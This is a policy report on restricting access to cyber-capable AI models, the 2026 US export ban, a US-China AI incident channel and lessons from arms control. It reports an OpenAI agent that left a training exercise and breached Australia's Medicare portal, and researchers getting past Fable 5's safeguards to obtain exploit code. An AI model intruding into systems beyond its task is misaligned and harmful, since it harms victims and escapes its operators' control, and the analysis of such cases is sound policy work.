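| 7 April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Company policy |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on testing advanced models | Executive order, with voluntary participation by companies |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models | Binding export-control directive |
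| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the ban | Decision after a review |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new frontier models | Company policy |

### Companies choose the defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that models this capable would soon reach people with no commitment to using them safely, so defenders needed to search their own code for flaws first. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

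Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including more from industries such as power, water and health care. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. Even after the expansion, the project reached far less than 1% of them.

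OpenAI admitted many more people, extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams after checking who they were. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A small group protecting critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses less but is not meant to be much more capable. OpenAI therefore sold a very capable model to everyone and restricted only some of its uses.

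Anthropic moved towards the same design. Since October it has offered three tiers of access, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*. An independent researcher with a passport can apply for the lowest tier and should hear back in about two days. The highest tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government".

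### The June executive order

The US government set out its own plan in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. This access period comes before a limited release like Project Glasswing, and the order sets no waiting period before a public release.

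The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, which they would struggle to obtain and use on their own.

Companies can decline to take part in the testing, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before a planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the final version voluntary in form but stresses how extensive a system it creates for testing models before release.

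The NSA, which runs the test, has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability, but it also breaks into foreign networks. The order calls for conditions on how the government may use the models it receives but doesn't specify them. Other states can't rule out that the NSA will use the models to look for zero-days in their systems during the weeks of testing.

### The ban on foreign users

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The two use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for such a general release and knew of no other developer that did. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the release of unsafe models "should be blocked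 or reversed", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

Two days later the government did roughly that to Anthropic, ordering it by letter to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

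Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. American export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code.

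If that is right, the ban kept very little from foreign attackers, who could use the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. Even so, the company's objection to the procedure is valid either way. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and transparent rules, but this order came without a written explanation of the danger.

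The ban lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, while Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

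Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any approval requirement. The two are legally consistent because the disclaimer limits only that section of the order, and export controls rest on other powers. But companies now know that officials can ban a model that worries them. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the model was still banned. Afterwards, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for their own tests.

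### Anthropic's pause and China's rules

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed training its next model. The pause doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors, and the company can end it at any time.

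Since 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules mostly concern content and personal data, and they exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in mainland China.

A 2021 Chinese regulation is more relevant. It requires technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and bars people from sharing details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Western researchers have argued that some of these reports reach Chinese intelligence, and other governments could have much the same worry about the NSA's early access. Neither set of rules stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights of its exploit-writing model, GLM-5.3.

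### Earlier controls on hacking tools

Governments have tried to restrict hacking tools before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control exports of them under their own laws. Its members include Russia and the United States but not China or Israel. In December 2013 the members added systems for producing, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They left the intrusion software itself off the list to avoid hampering researchers, but included the technology for developing it.

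Security researchers objected to that last item because explaining a new flaw often means showing how to exploit it, and the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher might then need a licence to warn a software maker in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

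The department shelved its proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability reporting and incident response. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The controls did give some governments leverage over spyware companies. Italy, for instance, revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But Italy had granted that licence in the first place, and such controls work only when the exporting government wants to refuse a licence.

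Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the market for spyware and hacking services. Under its voluntary code of practice, which 21 states initially backed in April 2025, governments should control exports, supervise their own agencies' use of such tools and avoid irresponsible sellers. The code doesn't ban the trade. Israel, where NSO Group developed the Pegasus spyware, did not sign the founding declaration.

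Both efforts deal with products made for hacking. A general-purpose model has no separate hacking component that a government could put on a list, so AI companies check the customer instead. This avoids part of the problem researchers raised in 2015, because verified defenders can keep working. The June ban brought the problem back by sorting people by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone is a defender or an attacker.

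### States without frontier labs

Countries without a leading AI company have to ask for access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) looks at the "middle powers", which have some international influence but can't match the United States or China in AI. By early June, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, and the European Union said Anthropic had offered it access after talks. OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. Most other governments and central banks had no such arrangement.

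Countries without access to the most capable models do benefit indirectly. When Microsoft or a Linux developer fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found, every user in the world can install the patch. But an American company is unlikely to search the software behind another country's tax office or a small bank's payment system. The country needs its own model, or permission to use someone else's, to search that software.

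Chatham House sees two choices for middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment to an AI company in return for access to its models. Or they can coordinate with each other by sharing threat information, building joint response teams and bargaining with AI companies as a bloc. Chatham House prefers coordination, and warns that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

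The ban began nine days after that article appeared. It supports the warning because it applied to citizens of America's closest allies, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Coordination is also limited, because pooling information doesn't give anyone a better model. A bloc would have some bargaining power as a large group of customers, but that may have little influence on the Commerce Department.

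Middle powers could also run an open-weight model on their own computers. It would be some months behind the frontier, but no foreign government could switch it off. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions give these countries a reason to rely on Chinese technology, which the US government does not want.

### What the head start is worth

The argument for restricting access is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to reach the level of Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. OpenAI got there much sooner, putting the comparable GPT-5.5 on general sale, with safeguards, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So within weeks, keeping this level of ability from ordinary attackers depended mainly on the quality of the companies' safeguards. Open-weight models, which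 lack that protection, were only months behind.

A delay of a few months can still be useful, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed. Defenders of restriction can fairly answer the point about open-weight models by saying they never expected the advantage to last. But keeping a model private does not speed up the checking and patching of flaws, which Anthropic itself considers the bottleneck. Slow patchers such as water utilities therefore gain little from the delay.

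Restricted access can also exclude weak organisations entirely, since applicants need security staff and paperwork that a small utility may not have. Companies have started to address this by building the models into products that others run. In August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 through security companies and announced $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A utility could then get some of the model's benefit through its security supplier without applying for access.

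The objection that restriction concentrates power is harder to answer. Two American companies, with some involvement from their government, now have a large say in who can defend themselves with the best tools. Publishing the models would spread that power but would also give attackers the models. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, and published criteria for access make favouritism easier to spot. Neither measure would have prevented the June ban, because a government can override a company's rules on access, and probably those of an independent body in its territory.

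Restricting access to a model for a few months seems worthwhile when the makers of widely used software get it first and fix the flaws they find. The case for excluding people only because they are foreign is much weaker. The June ban interrupted legitimate defenders' work and, on the public evidence, withheld little that attackers could not get elsewhere.

These restrictions also leave governments free to hack each other. The American agencies that break into foreign networks can use the models, and China has capable developers of its own. A rival that sees the NSA get new models first has more reason to build its own than to hold back.

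## The US–China incident channel and intrusions no state ordered

Limiting who can use a model does not prevent intrusions by the developer's own AI agents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into closed parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No government had ordered the intrusion, and the Australian government learned of it only in September.

### The Medicare breach

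An OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI said that the breach happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

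Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he ordered a forensic investigation, raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and questioned why the company had taken so long to notify Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries inside the Australian government as well.

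A second intrusion that no state ordered hit Hugging Face, a private company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Companies can usually settle such matters through the police and the courts. The Medicare breach also raises a diplomatic question, because the victim was a government and the company that ran the agent was based in another country.

### Whose act it is

International law normally treats what a private company does as the company's own act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the exceptions in 2001, in articles that courts and governments widely use. A state is responsible for a company's conduct if the company was exercising governmental powers granted by law, or was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state is also responsible if it later adopts the conduct as its own.

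None of these seems to fit the Medicare breach. OpenAI is based in the United States and cooperates with the government on testing, but that does not mean officials directed what its agents did in a training exercise. If the United States committed no wrong, Australia could not lawfully take countermeasures against it. Australia could still protest, restrict OpenAI's business in Australia, or use its own criminal and civil law against the company.

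The agent has no separate standing in these rules. It is neither an official nor a person, so lawyers have to look at who was running it. If a military hacking unit ran an agent that broke into a hospital network in the wrong country, the unit's state would be responsible, much as it is when an officer exceeds orders. Lack of intent would not by itself excuse the state, because the law of state responsibility does not generally require intent. Some specific rules do require it. The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage, so a state might not breach it if its agent accidentally stopped a water pump.

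Contractors are a harder case. Suppose an intelligence agency hires an AI company to search one foreign network, and the company's agent moves on to another. The commission's commentary suggests asking whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. That is difficult to judge when the agent's instructions were only a few sentences long and let it choose how to proceed.

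Space law avoids much of this problem. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state bears international responsibility for what its private companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. No comparable treaty exists for AI agents.

### Where "knowingly" fails

A state can also be at fault for what it allows others to do from its territory. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. The court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, partly because it kept a close watch on that stretch of coast. It did not presume this knowledge just because the mines lay in Albanian waters.

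Norm (c), one of the eleven UN norms, applies a similar idea to cyber operations. But it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", meaning acts for which a state is responsible, so a private company's intrusion does not normally qualify. Read literally, the norm would not cover the Medicare breach. A broader reading, which fits the norm's purpose better, would include private conduct that would be wrongful if a state had done it.

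Even on that reading, somebody has to know about the intrusion. The UN's guidance relies on the victim's government to give notice, but Australia could not do so in June because it did not know about the breach. The US government could not stop an intrusion that nobody had told it about. The company was best placed to notice, but a company that runs very large numbers of agents may overlook one that leaves its test. If it does, no official knows about the intrusion, and the state has not *knowingly* allowed it.

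Some lawyers would also hold a state responsible if it should have known about an intrusion. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, takes this view. Like the UN's guidance, it does not require states to monitor all the networks on their territory, which would be expensive and could threaten privacy. Monitoring a few AI companies' agents would be a much smaller task.

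The present rule discourages governments from requiring AI companies to report stray agents. A government that does will learn of more intrusions and come under more pressure to act on them, while one that never asks can say it didn't know. The disclosures of 2026 weaken that excuse somewhat, because every government now knows that stray agents can carry out intrusions. It is unclear whether the rule requires a state to know about the particular intrusion or whether this general knowledge is enough.

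Australia and the United States are close allies, so the Australian government had little reason to mistake the breach for an American attack. A Chinese ministry that found an American company's agent in its files would have much more reason to suspect one. The agent's operator might not know it was there, and an American denial would sound like any other denial of espionage.

### From Geneva to Beijing

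American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Joe Biden left office. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

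Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), the meeting helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* noted that China's account of the talks also called for better use of existing channels, including those between the two militaries.

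The two governments continued to quarrel over AI after the visit. A White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In June Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). Three months later Bessent was leading the American side in talks on AI safety.

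### What the two governments agreed in September

In early September, the United States was reportedly considering more than an alert system. *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (Reuters, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. The source said it had also floated the idea of asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. A White House official told Reuters that no AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September.

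On 16 September Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). Four days later he proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

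Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, the same week that Australia revealed the Medicare breach. Afterwards the US and Chinese governments published separate accounts with nearly the same wording on AI. Both said the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American one.

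The US and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the two leaders had agreed to use that name. The Chinese text still says "AI". The difference may be harmless, but it could matter if one side thought the channel covered only the most advanced systems and the other expected to hear about any stray agent.

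Both governments also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They had not yet concluded the memorandum on this.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject.

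Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this a major achievement of the trip. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

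| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Work to speed up | To be concluded as soon as possible |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent | Not in the September summary |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Only a general call for human control of AI |
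| Joint monitoring of AI-directed attacks | Reported as an American idea by an anonymous source | Not in the September summary |
| Labs policing themselves | Reported as an American idea by an anonymous source | Not in the September summary |

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. A quiet intrusion into a power company's network might not count as major. It is unclear, too, how much a human would have to do. A government could argue that the few approvals the operators gave in the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign counted as human involvement.

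### What made the Incidents at Sea Agreement work

The best-known model for managing dangerous encounters between rivals is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft had regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

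The agreement set rules for how captains should behave when their ships met, but did not limit the two navies' size or stop them from spying on each other. Captains had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and could not aim weapons at passing ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. The two sides would give notice of dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead. They would report incidents to each other through naval attachés and meet every year to review them.

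The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in 1985. Dangerous encounters had become less common, and naval officers could discuss incidents at the yearly meetings with little publicity. Both navies wanted to avoid losing ships and sailors by accident, so they had reason to comply even when relations were poor.

The agreement did not settle the underlying legal disputes. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea. The Americans claimed a right of innocent passage through Soviet territorial waters, and the Soviet Union denied that they had one there. The captains understood each other, so clearer communication would not have resolved the dispute. An AI incident channel between the United States and China would have the same limitation if the two governments disagreed about whether an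 intrusion was lawful.

AI incidents are also harder to manage than encounters at sea. A captain knows that a collision has happened and usually which ship was involved, while the victim of an intrusion may notice nothing for months. The two navies could order their captains to follow the rules, but many of the AI agents that might cause an incident belong to private companies. The September announcement provides only for communication, whereas the 1972 agreement also set rules of conduct.

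### Earlier hotlines

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on several links for cyber incidents, including a phone line between the White House and Russia's Security Council and a channel through the centres they already used to exchange messages about nuclear weapons. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used those centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but hackers had already stolen and leaked the Democratic Party's emails. Russia denied responsibility. A hotline is of little use against an operation that the other government ordered and intends to continue.

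In 2015, Obama and Xi planned a hotline alongside their pledge on commercial hacking, but there is little public record of the hotline being used. The accompanying dialogue on cybercrime met several times before the first Trump administration replaced it with another, which met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed.

China's handling of past military crises also suggests that it might not answer an incident channel when one is needed. For hours after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, senior Chinese officials would not take the American ambassador's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. One explanation is that Chinese officials do not want to respond before the leadership has decided on a position. Chinese officials have also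 argued that crisis hotlines can encourage the United States to keep operating close to China by making it feel safer.

### How an AI alert could go wrong

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese ministry's network. For the channel to help, the company has to notice and tell the US government, and officials have to decide the incident is serious enough to report. They then send a message to Beijing, where whoever receives it has to pass it to the investigators. If the investigators believe it, China may treat the intrusion as an accident. The two sides can then work out what the agent took and make sure it has stopped.

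According to EconoTimes, the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes summarises, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for reporting and responding, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

Neither government has much reason to volunteer bad news. An alert may reveal that a company has lost control of a model, or help the other side find a weakness. Officials may also hesitate to report an intrusion that the victim has not found and may never find. But if they wait until the victim complains, the alert will look like an excuse.

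Credibility is probably the hardest part. A government that had ordered an intrusion could use the channel to blame a stray agent, and its message might be identical to an honest one. The sender could make its account more believable by reporting the intrusion before the victim found it, handing over some of the agent's activity records, and naming the files the agent had taken. A spy service would give up more by doing this than by simply denying involvement. But an honest sender might also withhold the records, because they could reveal how the company's model works.

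AI companies run so many agents that requiring them to report every minor trespass could make the serious cases hard to spot. But if the threshold is too high, the channel would leave out breaches like the one in Australia, where the harm was apparently small but the victim was a government.

### Reasons for doubt and for trying

The American doubts are partly about competition. When the two leaders agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even Bessent, who promoted the channel, warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. He has argued that keeping American labs ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that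 people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, sharing too much about testing or incidents could help China catch up.

The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a conservative assessment of the Beijing summit, concludes that strategic competition has not changed and that future talks will be about managing tensions, testing commitments and limiting risks. That is a reason to expect little from the channel, but hardly to oppose it, because an alert system can be useful to governments that expect to remain rivals.

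Supporters make a similar argument. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even these. Wu reported that some experts thought the September agreements were important despite the lack of a breakthrough, because working groups could stop problems from escalating.

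In China, Fudan University considers the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and presents the May summit as part of a broader effort to stabilise relations. Xi has also publicly tied AI safety to that effort. But Beijing has its own reasons for distrust. It has long objected to American chip controls, and the US Commerce Department moved to tighten them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should report its AI failures to a government that is trying to hold back China's AI industry.

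The channel still seems worth setting up, since it requires little of either side and neither would have to give up a capability. It is best suited to a real accident that the responsible government knows about and wants to explain. The Medicare breach shows that the government might often not know. Australia would have learned nothing through such a channel in June unless OpenAI had noticed the breach and reported it to someone who could use the channel. The US and Chinese governments could each require their own companies to report such intrusions quickly, without waiting for the other to agree.

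## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapon in the middle of the Cold War, going much further than an incident channel, which only requires two governments to talk to each other. Nearly every state has joined it, although it has no inspectors or other reliable way to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then broke it on an enormous scale. Supporters of a treaty on state hacking often cite the Convention because developing biological weapons, like developing malicious code, is cheap, easy to hide and hard to tell apart from legitimate work.

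### The Geneva Protocol and Nixon's decision

Poison gas killed roughly 100,000 soldiers in the First World War. Governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war, but they remained free to make and store them. Many joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind, so for them the Protocol was only a promise not to use such weapons first. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the Protocol, spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

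By the 1960s the United States had a large biological weapons programme. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited research to defence. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military value. Victims take days to fall ill, and wind or sunlight can ruin an attack or carry it back to the attacker. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Brown and Friedman's *A Cyber Warfare Convention?*, an Israeli study of what the bans on chemical and biological weapons imply for hacking, adds that a biological arsenal may even weaken a nuclear power's deterrent, because it suggests that the country would answer a biological attack in kind rather than with a nuclear strike.

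The advisers also worried about poorer states. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that it was not in the United States' interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A country that could never afford nuclear weapons might be able to threaten American cities with germs, and it would learn how from American research. On this argument, it made sense for the United States to give up its biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

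The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the biological weapons programme. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect people across a very large area. But the United States could do without these weapons because it had nuclear weapons and the strongest air force in the world. Nixon also had a political reason to give them up, since he was being criticised for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

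### A ban that turns on purpose

Britain proposed in 1968 that states deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1971. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise also covers weapons and equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It bans materials according to their purpose instead of listing forbidden microbes.

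The negotiators could hardly have worded the convention differently. Brown and Friedman explain that a vaccine maker often has to grow a dangerous microbe, weaken it and produce it in bulk, and that a weapons maker can use the same methods and equipment to produce a more dangerous one. A ban on anthrax bacteria would have stopped work on anthrax vaccines. A list of banned microbes would also have gone out of date, whereas the 1972 wording covers microbes that nobody had yet imagined, including the viruses that researchers designed with AI in 2026.

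The drawback is that an inspector has to judge intent. James Lewis, the former consultant to the UN's cyber experts, recalls in an August 2026 article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that governments once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. *Trump-Xi Summit*, by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how Anthropic tried to judge the intentions of people who asked its models about dangerous biology. The company considered the microbes involved, the user's country, the credibility of the user's institution and whether the user was hiding an identity or location. One user still got help because the request was about weakening a microbe, which vaccine researchers also do.

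The Convention does little to settle such questions. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now. The Soviet government opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States could accept a treaty without them because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons. Many other agreements have even weaker oversight. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40% have no oversight at all.

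### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the work after signing the Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992, said that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and the whole Soviet programme about twice as many. Its scientists worked on plague and smallpox and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

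Alibek said a factory at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war had come. Historians treat some of Alibek's claims with caution, but Americans who visited the factory in the 1990s found ten 20,000-litre fermentation tanks.

Many Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had really ended its biological weapons programme. No inspector could show them that it had, and they knew how easily they were hiding their own. Leading Soviet biologists had also persuaded the government that genetic engineering would produce better weapons. Because nobody could check compliance, the convention neither reassured Soviet officials nor exposed Soviet cheating.

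### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention, which the Soviet government denied. Some American scientists, including Meselson, considered the meat explanation plausible for years.

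Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. The damage was worst in the chest, which meant the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the region when they died, admitted that the military was responsible.

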